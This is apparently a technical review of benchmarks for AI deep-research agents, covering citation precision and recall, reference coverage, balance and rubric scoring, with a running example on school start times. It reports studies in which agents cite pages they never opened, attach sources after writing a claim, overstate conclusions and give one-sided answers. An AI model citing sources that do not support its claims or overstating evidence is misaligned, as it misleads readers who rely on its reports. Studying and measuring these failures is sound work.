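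The TREC track gives half credit for partial support in both precision and recall. To save work, its assessors judge only the first document cited for each sentence. The passage lists Bell before Brook, so weighted precision is 2.5/4 = 0.625 and weighted recall is 2.5/5 = 0.50. If the agent had listed Brook first, the reader would have had the same evidence, but the assessors would not have judged Bell, and the scores would have been 1.5/4 = 0.375 and 1.5/5 = 0.30.

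The names of the measures don't reliably indicate how they are calculated. Hwang and colleagues list both citation precision and citation recall for eight of twelve benchmarks, including DeepResearch Bench. But FACT doesn't count all the claims in a report, so neither of its measures is recall in the sense defined above.

Even figures from the same benchmark may not be comparable over time. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the FACT judge, after finding that it agreed with people on over 90% of a sample of 100 pairs. GPT-5.4-mini replaced Gemini in May 2026, according to the DeepResearch Bench project page. Higher accuracy after that date could come from a better agent, a more lenient judge or both. To separate these effects, an evaluator would have to rescore the old reports with the new judge.

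### Working links with unsupported facts

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller and colleagues applied their three checks, for link, topic and facts, to the same citations. They tested 14 language models that searched the web and wrote cited reports. The questions came from a set of 130 drawn from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. A program, not a language model, then extracted the citations and the sentences they belonged to.

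An LLM judge checked the topic by reading up to 5,000 characters of the page, and checked the facts by comparing details in the sentence, such as numbers and dates, with the page. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate the fact check.

These are the results for seven of the models. The second column gives the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

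| Model | Cited report produced | Link opens | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

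For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked, but the rate at which cited pages supported the facts ranged from 24% to 77%. For GPT-5.4, only one link check in 2,159 failed and nearly all the pages were on topic, yet fewer than half supported the facts. Someone who opened a few links and skimmed the pages would probably trust such a report too much.

Some of these figures may rest on few reports. One share in the second column is 83.3%, which is 25 out of 30 but does not match any whole number out of 130. Several other models' shares also fit 30 but not 130, so each of these models probably answered 30 questions, or a multiple of 30, instead of all 130. Pixtral Large, an open model with 51.4% support, produced a cited report for only 16.7% of its questions, which would be five reports if it answered 30.

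The support figures are also much lower than the 78% to 90% that Du and colleagues found for deep research agents a year earlier, although many of the questions may have been the same. The two studies tested different systems, used different judges and matched sentences to citations differently, so the gap doesn't show that agents got worse. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it. Under this rule, a paragraph with three uncited sentences and a fourth with a link that supports only the fourth would score 1/4. If the link were matched to the fourth sentence alone, the paragraph would score 1/1.

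### Why support fell as agents searched more

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search by capping tool calls (searches and similar actions) at seven levels from 2 to 150. The table shows the share of citations whose page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
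| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average fall in support rate of about 42%, which is the mean of two percentage-point falls, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its initial support rate and Claude lost 28%. Because the two results differ so much, their average is little help in predicting what a third model would do.

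The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, where a model that has gathered many pages finds it harder to track which page contains which fact, so it mixes facts up or cites the wrong page. They note that links still opened and pages stayed on topic at every level of searching, so the agents were still choosing suitable sources, and the problem would lie in how the models combined them.

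The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from other changes that come with more searching. An agent that has made only two tool calls can probably write just a few simple claims, each close to the wording of one page. After 150 calls, it can compare studies, combine figures and go into detail, and these claims are harder to support even for a writer who remembers every source perfectly.

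More searching could also lower the score because of how the evaluator counts. The judge compares each sentence with one cited page at a time. If a sentence combines findings about sleep and car crashes, and cites a page for each, neither page supports the whole sentence and both citations can fail. A judge that read the two pages together would accept the sentence. Such sentences probably become more common as an agent gathers more sources. Longer reports may also have more sentences that share one citation at the end of a passage, and the matching rule can cause more failures there.

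The pattern for GPT-5.4 is hard to explain by overload alone. More than half of the fall in its support rate came between 2 and 10 tool calls, when the agent still had few pages to keep track of. The rate then fell by only 9 points between 10 and 100 calls, and by 20 points at the last step. Onweller and colleagues conclude that even a modest increase in sources can overwhelm a model. But the 78.6% rate at 2 calls may be unreliable, since they don't give the number of reports at each level. It could come from as few as 11 supported citations out of 14.

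A follow-up could test overload more directly by adding irrelevant pages while keeping the question and the useful pages fixed. If support still fell, the amount of material would be the likely cause. Researchers could also check each unsupported claim against every other page the agent had read. A match would suggest that the agent had confused its sources, and no match would suggest that it had made the claim up.

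Until someone runs such tests, the results show only that these two models' citations scored worse under this evaluation when the models could search more, not that searching less would give a better report. An agent limited to two tool calls may cite accurately because it has found very little to write about.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Even if every citation in the school passage fully supported its claim, and precision and recall were both 1.00, the claims could still be false because the sources could be wrong.

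To deal with this, *CompareDR* judges the citation and the fact separately. The judge may use additional sources to decide whether a claim is true, but those sources don't count towards the verdict on the original citation. Claim E could therefore fail on its citation and still turn out to be true, if a real study found fewer car crashes. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) also looks for outside evidence, and labels statements right, wrong or unknown, whether or not they have a citation. It could check claim D, which FACT would ignore, but its verdict wouldn't show whether the agent had a source for the claim.

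The supported claims may also be minor. A report could score 1.00 by stating only that some schools start at 8:00 and others at 9:00, with a timetable cited for each. *From Retrieval to Customer Context* allows a system that cites three obviously relevant records to get full precision, to avoid penalizing restraint. It adds a separate score for the strength of the evidence, so that a system that reports little doesn't win on precision alone.

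A report can also get a perfect score while leaving out sources that disagree with it. Suppose five studies found higher marks after a later start and five found no change. A report could cite only the first five, describe each accurately and still mislead the school board. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents, found that some deep research systems cited sources very thoroughly but still gave highly one-sided answers to debate questions.

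## Testing whether the agent found the right evidence and used it

An agent can cite every source accurately and still use evidence badly. It may miss the most important papers, gather only one side of a dispute, or write from memory and attach a source afterwards. Comparing claims with the cited text doesn't reveal these failures. To detect them, an evaluator needs something more, such as an expert's reading list, a collection of documents from both sides, or a second run of the agent with altered sources.

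### Comparing the references with a published survey

Reference coverage is the share of the works in an expert's reference list that the report also cites. *ReportBench* takes these lists from literature surveys. It collected 678 peer-reviewed surveys posted on arXiv since 2020 and extracted the references cited in each survey's main text. A language model then read each survey and wrote a question that the survey would ideally answer. Some questions name only a field, while others specify subtopics, methods or journals. The benchmark uses 100 of these questions.

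Each question sets a cut-off date to keep the agent from citing work newer than the survey. Some models ignored the date and retrieved the survey itself, so the designers added an instruction not to cite it. An agent could still read the survey and copy its references, but the low scores below suggest this rarely happened.

To score a report, a program opens its links, and a language model picks out the scholarly articles and their titles. The evaluator compares these titles with the survey's bibliography:

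reference precision = cited works that are in the bibliography ÷ all works the report cites

reference recall = cited works that are in the bibliography ÷ all works in the bibliography

Reference recall is therefore a form of reference coverage in which one survey serves as the expert. Neither measure depends on what the report says about a work. Suppose a published review of school start times cites 40 works, including Adams and Cole but not Bell or Brook. The school passage would have a reference precision of 2/5, or 0.40, and a recall of 2/40, or 0.05. Cole would count as a success even though claim C overstates Cole's result, and Bell would count as a failure even though it fully supports claim B.

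*ReportBench* checks the statements separately. For a cited statement, a language model finds the most relevant passage on the cited page and judges whether the two agree. For an uncited factual statement, two models with web access each judge three times whether it is true, and the majority decides. These are the results for three systems in July 2025:

| System | Works cited per report | Reference precision | Reference recall | Cited statements that match their source | Uncited statements judged true |
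|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.89 | 0.385 | 0.033 | 78.87% | 95.83% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.42 | 0.145 | 0.036 | 72.94% | 92.21% |
| o3 with search tools | 12.26 | 0.299 | 0.031 | 31.43% | 82.22% |

OpenAI Deep Research, which ran on o3 at the time, found nearly the same share of the works in the bibliographies as plain o3, but its cited statements matched their sources more than twice as often. The test's designers suspect that the difference comes from an extra writing stage in the agent. They also limited plain o3 to five tool calls, so the conditions weren't equal.

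### What a recall of 3% means

The surveys cite 153 works on average, so a report that cites ten works can reach a recall of only about 6.5% (10/153), even if all ten are in the survey's bibliography. OpenAI's agent reached about half of that maximum.

Multiplying the number of cited works by the precision gives a rough count of matches. OpenAI's agent had about 3.8 per report and Gemini's had about 4.7, so Gemini's agent cited over 22 more works for about one more match. Their recall is almost equal, but OpenAI's agent cited few works and chose them fairly well by this standard, while most of the works Gemini's agent cited were not in the survey.

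A report can have low recall without missing anything important. Many references in a survey support the same or overlapping statements, so *ReportBench* treats recall as a secondary signal. Ten well-chosen studies might also serve a school board better than 153.

An evaluator has to know which works matter most to recognize a good short list. Patel and colleagues use a language model to mark the essential references in human-written related-work sections of research papers, then measure coverage of only those references. They found that many of the references were not essential and depended on how the writers framed their paper. If eight of the 40 works in the review of school start times were essential, including Adams but not Cole, the school passage would score 1/8, or 0.125, instead of 0.05.

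Even then, the list comes from one group of authors. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) compared reference lists written by people with automatic rankings of papers. An LLM judge scored the human lists as less relevant to the topic than the best rankings. People tended to leave out lesser-known work and authors they hadn't collaborated with. But the judge couldn't account for some citations that experts have good reason to include, such as foundational papers and software tools. The paper recommends reporting both agreement with the human list and the judge's relevance scores.

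Reference precision has the same problem. OpenAI's score of 0.385 means that 61.5% of the works it cited were missing from the survey's bibliography, but some of these may be good papers that the survey's authors didn't know or had no room for. Where a topic has several surveys, an evaluator could combine their bibliographies and give more weight to works that most of the surveys cite.

### Measuring one-sided answers

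*DeepTRACE* measures citation quality and balance. For each report, it builds two matrices with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. The citation matrix records which sources each statement cites. The factual support matrix records which sources an LLM judge says support each statement, whether or not the statement cites them.

For the school passage, suppose Bell's paper also mentions that one district in six had adopted a later start. The two matrices, combined into one table, would look like this. Ellis is missing because the method leaves out sources whose text is unavailable.

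| Claim | Adams | Bell | Brook | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: students slept longer | Cited, supports | | | |
| B: fewer late arrivals | | Cited, supports | Cited only | |
| C: exam marks rise | | | | Cited only |
| D: one district in six | | Supports only | | |
| E: fewer car crashes | | | | |

Two measures follow:

citation accuracy = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations = 2/4 = 0.50

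citation thoroughness = citations that support their claim ÷ all pairs in which a source supports a claim = 2/3 = 0.67

Thoroughness is below 1 because the report had a source for claim D and didn't cite it there.

To measure balance, the researchers used 168 questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies. The questions lean towards one side. For example, one asks why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. The judge labels each statement in the answer as for, against or neutral towards that view, and an answer without statements on both sides counts as one-sided. These are the results from August 2025:

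| Agent | One-sided answers | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 62.1% | 13.2% |

The paper reports that citation accuracy ranges from 40% to 80%. The lower figure comes from its text, which gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, but its results table gives 50.3%. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its answers had about three accurate citations each, but the listed sources supported only 2.5% of the roughly seven relevant statements per answer.

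GPT-5's agent had the best citations by both measures but gave one-sided answers to more than half of the questions, even though one opposing sentence was enough to pass. Some of these answers may have followed the wording of the question, since a user who asks why something is true is asking for reasons on one side. Testing neutral versions of the same questions would help show how much of the one-sidedness comes from the wording and how much from the agent.

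### Auditing which documents the agent opened

When an answer is one-sided, an evaluator has to follow the search to tell whether the agent failed to find the opposing evidence or found it and left it out.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed pool of documents and scores each from −1 to +1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. It then compares the average score of the pool with the average score of the documents the agent opened. If five studies find that marks rise when school starts later (+1 each) and five find that they fall (−1 each), the pool averages 0. An agent that opens three of the +1 studies and one of the −1 studies has an average of (3 − 1)/4, or +0.5.

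The order of the search results had a large effect. The researchers ran a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debate tasks, once with supporting documents listed first and once with opposing documents listed first, and repeated this three times. After the agent had read two documents, the averages for the two orders differed by 0.58 on a scale two points wide. The order also changed what the agent searched for next. Both runs in each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth search, 64% of the pairs had different queries.

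The researchers also offer a method, called CESS, for estimating the pool's average from the documents that an agent happened to open. A model first predicts the score of every document in the pool, using information available before the search. Each opened document then corrects the average prediction. If the agent opened a document with score Y and predicted score m, the correction depends on

(Y − m) ÷ (N × p × s),

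where N is the number of documents in the pool, p is the probability that the agent would choose this document, and s is the probability that the search would last this long. In a pool of ten, with s = 1, a document near the top with p = 0.5 has a weight of 1/(10 × 0.5), or 0.2. A document far down the list with p = 0.05 has a weight of 2. Documents that the agent was likely to open anyway therefore count for less. The method averages these corrections over the maximum number of search rounds, and then moves the result part of the way back to the prediction, because a few heavily weighted documents could distort it.

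On the Open Deep Research runs, the average error was 0.573 for the opened documents and 0.229 for CESS. But the prediction alone, which ignores everything the agent read, had an error of 0.240, so the correction helped only slightly. It helped more on 200 medical review questions, where the error was 0.257 for the prediction, 0.174 for the opened documents and 0.158 for CESS.

CESS suits experiments better than audits of commercial agents because it requires the probability of each choice and a pool of documents fixed in advance. The pool's average can also differ from the correct answer, because with equal weights, ten poor studies would affect it more than two good ones.

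The corrected figure also can't show how much an agent's way of searching matters, because a successful correction removes the difference between two searches of the same pool. To measure that difference, Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 searches in which documents were selected either by the agent or at random, and the search ended either when the agent decided to stop or at a fixed limit. When they repeated the runs, the effect of letting the agent select documents was moderately consistent, but the effect of letting it decide when to stop was not.

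### Finding evidence without using it

An agent may also open an important document and then ignore it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured these steps separately in ten models. They wrote 1,000 small collections of documents about fictional people and events so the models couldn't answer from memory.

In one experiment, the first page of results contained one document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first made nine of the ten models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses left the result for the tenth unclear. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the researchers detected an effect of order in only one model.

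When the wrong document came first, the models failed at different steps. Claude Opus 5 opened the right document in only 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the wrong answer in those runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. These wrong-answer rates may be somewhat too high, because the count can include answers that mention the wrong candidate without choosing it.

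In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer in advance. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 42 points, and its searches returned opposing evidence much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points, though its searches returned opposing evidence as often as before. When the researchers told the models to look for opposing evidence, a model sometimes opened more of it but became less accurate. Counting the opposing sources an agent opened is therefore not a reliable measure of how well it used them.

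The documents in these experiments were only about 17 words long, and the agents could make only a few tool calls, so the effects may differ in size in real research. Some evidence suggests that their direction would be the same. In *DeepRewind* (2026), a research agent based on GPT-4o did worse when the experimenters gave it supportive, contradictory or distracting evidence at the start, and contradictory evidence did the most harm.

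### Attaching a source after writing the answer

Suppose an agent has learned in training that students sleep longer after a later school start. It writes claim A from memory, then searches for a source, finds Adams and cites it. The citation is identical to that of an agent that read Adams before writing the claim.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as correct if the source supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a document that the model retrieved and that causally affected the statement.

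A reader who only wants to confirm claim A may not care whether the agent found Adams before or after settling on its answer, because Adams supports the claim either way. But an agent that starts with an answer and searches for sources that agree is unlikely to discover that the answer is wrong. The order also matters in law and medicine, where sources can be too complex for a simple check and readers may trust a citation as a sign of how the agent reached its answer.

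The simplest test uses the agent's logs. Hirsch and colleagues collect every passage in an agent's input that is relevant to a sentence the agent wrote, and check whether these passages support the sentence. If they don't, the content came from the model's memory or was invented. In AI-Q, an open system from Nvidia, the orchestrator that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were sentences its input didn't support. In the rest, the orchestrator had the supporting material but omitted citations or gave incomplete ones. However, this test can't show that the agent used a passage, since a sentence written from memory may happen to agree with the input.

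Wallat and colleagues therefore changed the sources and ran the model again. They used Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, and questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The experimenters copy a few words from a cited statement and add them to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers again, with the altered document among its sources.
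4. The experimenters check whether the model now cites the altered document for the same statement.

In the school example, they might add "students slept longer" to Brook's survey of parents. The survey would still contain no data on sleep, so a model that cites sources for their content should not cite it for claim A. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, in 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

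These rates have no baseline, and a model might have cited some of the documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added runs without the planted words. For documents that the first answer had cited for another sentence, counting any citation of the document gave rates of 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the high rates are not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

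The baseline was zero for retrieved documents that the first answer hadn't cited. With the planted words added, such a document was cited for 13% of the statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions combined, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The earlier 57% may be higher partly because Wallat and colleagues counted only statements that reappeared in the second answer. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same small model by rewarding correct answers. None had a detectably lower rate than the original model, although the test supplied fixed passages and didn't let the agents search.

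The test shows that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites, but a citation that moves doesn't prove post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered document does contain the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the documents may just be following instructions. The model may also have used the original source in the first run.

Removing a document tests its influence more directly. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was given ten documents and asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the question's writers had listed as evidence. The experimenters then removed each document in turn. One of the cited documents had little influence, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. This is a single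 example, and the test counted a change in citations as influence even if the answer stayed the same.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies removal to agents that search in several steps. The experimenters delete one of the ten results from one search, keep everything before that point unchanged, and let the agent continue. This captures the result's effect on later searches, but a result that affects later searches doesn't always need a citation. For example, a news article may lead an agent to Adams's study. Deleting the article could change the whole report, even though the report was right to cite only the study.

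### Citing pages without opening them

Logs also record whether an agent opened the pages it cites. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) checked this for two current models with web search on 65 research questions. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mostly from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters.

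A search snippet can contain the fact that the report needs, so a model that didn't open the page didn't necessarily write from memory. But snippets often omit the limits of a finding, for example that Cole's finding covers only mathematics marks at one school.

The researchers therefore measured how often a report's main conclusions were stronger or broader than the full text of its cited documents supported. For each conclusion, one agent gathered supporting evidence from those documents and another gathered qualifications and counter-evidence. A judge then rated the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as materially misleading. The method can't detect opposing studies that the report didn't cite.

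Both models answered 61 of the questions again in a test of whether reading more would help. The test varied whether the models received the full text of the documents they had originally cited, and whether the prompt included an instruction to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions rated 3 or more.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
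|---|---|---|
| Original reports from web search | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full text only | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The exact shares are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or more. But the same judge rated all four conditions, and the combination produced the fewest overstatements for both models. Full text alone helped modestly, so an agent that opens every page it cites may still overstate what the pages show.

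## Scoring the content of the answer with rubrics, reference reports and human preference

To score how well a report answers the question, evaluators compare it with a list of points or with another report, or ask people which of two answers they prefer. Most of these methods use only the text, so a claim with an invented source can score as high as a claim with a good one.

### How a rubric becomes a score

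Each point in a rubric has a weight for its importance. An LLM judge reads the report and marks how far it satisfies each point, for example 0, 0.5 or 1. If w is a point's weight and m is its mark, then

rubric score = sum of w × m over all points ÷ sum of the positive weights.

Some rubrics also list faults, such as dangerous advice, with negative weights. A report with no faults that satisfies every positive point scores 1.

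Suppose the rubric for the school question has four points of equal weight.

| Rubric point | Claim that satisfies it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on sleep | A | 1 |
| Effect on exam marks | C | 1 |
| Effect on road safety | E | 1 |
| Drawbacks for families | None | 0 |

The school passage scores 3/4 on the rubric despite the faulty citations for claims C and E. Deleting every citation would leave the five claims unchanged, so the rubric score would stay at 0.75, but strict citation recall would fall from 0.40 to 0.

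The two scores can also move in opposite directions. If the agent deleted claims C, D and E, recall would rise to 1.00 because good sources support both remaining claims, but the rubric score would fall to 0.25. If it instead added an unsourced sentence about the cost of childcare, the rubric score would rise to 1.00 and recall would fall to 2/6, or 0.33.

The score also depends on the weights. The original passage would score 3/5, or 0.60, if the drawbacks for families counted double, and 4/5, or 0.80, if sleep counted double instead.

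### Where the points come from

For ScholarQA-CS2, Bragg and colleagues gave an LLM judge ten answers to each question, eight from research systems and two from ordinary language models. The judge extracted each answer's main points, labelled each point as critical or merely valuable, and merged similar points.

The benchmark's coverage score is the weighted average of the marks, with critical points counting double. For example, if a report fully covers one critical point, partly covers another and misses a valuable one, its coverage is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/5, or 0.60.

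In an earlier version of the benchmark, two annotators chose the points, so the list could reflect their preferences. Pooling ten answers gives a broader list, but it can't include a point that all ten systems missed, and it could include a mistake that several of them made.

Pooling also slightly favours the systems in the pool. When Bragg and colleagues rebuilt the rubrics without one system's answers, three of the five systems lost an average of 2.5 points out of 100, and the other two lost less than one. With only four systems in the pool, the average loss was five points. A new agent may therefore score a little lower than an equally good one whose answers were used to build the rubric.

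Scoring coverage alone would encourage agents to include everything, so ScholarQA-CS2 also measures relevance, the share of paragraphs that directly help answer the question. A ten-paragraph report with two irrelevant paragraphs on the history of school timetables would score 0.80.

ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, draws its rubric items from survey papers. *ReportBench* also uses surveys, but it compares reference lists, while a ResearchQA rubric mostly concerns what the answer says. Like a reference list, the rubric will lack anything the survey missed or that was discovered later.

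A model can also research a question before writing the rubric's points. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a search agent collect facts, requirements and common mistakes for each question, then turn them into yes-or-no points. For a question about attention, a component of language models, one point might require the answer to include at least two efficient methods, and another might forbid a particular error about the amount of computation required. All points count equally, so the score is the share satisfied. Mei and colleagues designed these rubrics for training. They argue that rubrics written from a model's memory tend to check clarity and coherence but miss the facts that matter most.

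Rubrics written by experts cost more. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses rubrics written by doctors. It tests how well a model responds but doesn't require the model to search the web.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,593 human-written rubric criteria for 101 questions, on subjects from machine learning to consumer purchases. Three people worked on each rubric. The researchers call them experts because they had strong science or engineering backgrounds and were skilled at designing such tests, but they weren't necessarily specialists in the question's subject.

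ResearchRubrics gives each criterion a weight from −5 to +5. On the question of whether social media has done society more good than harm, a report earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for discussing regulation, and loses 4 for making sweeping statements about mental health without citations. In the paper's example, a report covers the five areas, omits regulation and partly meets the negative criterion, so it loses 2 points instead of 4. Its total is divided by the 8 points available, giving (5 + 0 − 2)/8, or 0.375.

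Sharma and colleagues also tried yes-or-no grading, which counts partial satisfaction as none. This lowered all three agents' average scores, but it raises the score in the example to 5/8, or 0.625, because the report no longer loses points for a fault that is only partly present.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on requests from the company's users. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, developed the rubrics with help from a language model. Each task has about 39 points, which the judge marks as met or unmet.

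DRACO's penalties can outweigh all the points a report earns. For example, a report might earn 150 of the 200 points available on a medical rubric but make one dangerous recommendation with a weight of −500. Its total would be −350, which the benchmark records as a score of 0.

### Citations as one criterion among several

Only some rubrics include points about citations. None of the five benchmarks describes a step where the judge opens the cited sources to score these points.

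| Benchmark | Points about citations | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2, coverage and relevance | None; citations have their own scores | The answer |
| ResearchQA | Some require the answer to cite particular papers | The answer |
| HealthBench | No separate category | The conversation and the response |
| ResearchRubrics | 3.5% of points | The report |
| DRACO | 12% of points | The report |

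A judge that reads only the report can check whether it cites a source, but not whether the source supports the claim. The references category in ResearchRubrics is supposed to cover both, but the prompt restricts the judge to evidence in the report.

Suppose the school rubric had a fifth point for citing a study for each effect the passage describes. The judge would accept the Ellis citation because it looks like any other, and the passage would score 4/5, or 0.80. Without citations, it would score 3/5, or 0.60. The extra point would penalize missing citations but not invented ones.

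On ResearchRubrics, Gemini's agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. For each category, Sharma and colleagues calculate the share of a report's failures that came from it, averaged over the tasks that have points in that category. They don't give a score for each category. The ranges below cover all three agents and both ways of grading.

| Category | Share of all points | Share of failures |
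|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirements | 27.7% | 24–29% |
| Implicit requirements | 39.4% | 45–49% |
| Synthesis of information | 15.8% | 25–29% |
| References | 3.5% | 12–17% |
| Communication | 7.8% | 13–20% |
| Following instructions | 5.8% | 13–21% |

An implicit requirement is something a well-informed reader would expect without asking for it, such as the side effects of a treatment. These requirements accounted for the most failures, but they are also the largest category. Sharma and colleagues conclude from the low number of communication failures that agents communicate well. This doesn't follow, because a category with few points can't account for many failures.

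The figures for references are also easy to misread, because they cover different sets of tasks. Points about references make up 3.5% of the points across all tasks, but 12% to 17% of the failures in tasks that have at least one such point. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't show that agents fail these points several times as often as others.

DRACO gives a score for each category. The table shows these scores as percentages for five of the seven systems tested. Claude Opus 4.6 was a standard model with search and code tools.

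| System | Factual accuracy | Breadth and depth | Presentation | Citation quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 67.9 | 66.0 | 90.3 | 64.6 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9 | 59.9 | 87.1 | 51.5 | 59.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4 | 51.4 | 63.2 | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 39.7 | 38.7 | 58.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 |

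DRACO judges citation quality mainly by whether an answer cites primary documents. For example, a task about industrial robots in Saudi Arabia calls for official documents on the government's economic plan. This criterion is closer to reference coverage than to citation precision.

All five systems scored highest on presentation, and Gemini's agent scored 32 points higher on presentation than on accuracy. A reader who judged its reports by their clarity and organization would probably overestimate their accuracy.

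Perplexity's agent came first on the company's own benchmark, which is a reason for caution. However, two steps in building the benchmark probably made it harder for that agent. The original requests came from users who had been dissatisfied with a Perplexity answer, and the designers revised any task on which the agent scored above 90%.

The percentages also depend on the judge. Perplexity's agent scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, though it came first each time. Scores from different rubric benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

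### Comparing a report with a reference report

In early tests for DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues found that a judge scoring one report at a time tended to give high marks to all of them. They therefore designed RACE, the part of the benchmark that scores report quality, to compare each report with a reference report on the same task. (FACT, described earlier, scores the citations.)

RACE's four dimensions are comprehensiveness, depth of insight, instruction following and readability. The judge weights the dimensions to suit the task, repeating this several times and averaging the results. It then writes criteria for each dimension, with weights that add up to 1, and scores both reports on every criterion.

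Suppose the criteria for the school question produce these scores:

| Dimension | Weight | Agent's report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Depth of insight | 0.4 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction following | 0.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.1 | 9 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The final score is

RACE score = report's total ÷ (report's total + reference's total) = 7/(7 + 8) = 0.467,

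which the benchmark would give as 46.7. A score of 50 means that the report did as well as the reference. Against a weaker reference with a total of 6, the same report would score 7/13, or 53.8.

These are the results for the four deep research agents that Du and colleagues tested. The last column converts the overall score, S, into a share of the reference report's total score, using S/(100 − S). This share is approximate because the benchmark averages scores over tasks.

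| Agent | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instructions | Readability | Overall | Share of reference's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 48.9 | 96% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.9 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 47.1 | 47.0 | 89% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 40.7 | 39.4 | 46.4 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 73% |
| Grok Deeper Search | 38.0 | 35.4 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 40.2 | 67% |

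Perplexity's agent is less than five points behind OpenAI's, which corresponds to about 16 percentage points in the last column. Sharma and colleagues mistakenly treat scores below 50 on DeepResearch Bench as similar evidence to scores below 70% on their own rubrics. A report that fully matched the reference would score only 50 on RACE, the DeepResearch Bench metric.

Du and colleagues argue that the dimensions are partly independent, citing the fact that OpenAI's agent beat Gemini's on instruction following. But the difference was only 0.09 points, and otherwise the agents rank in the same order on all four dimensions. The dimensions may measure related qualities, or the judge's general impression of a report may affect all four scores.

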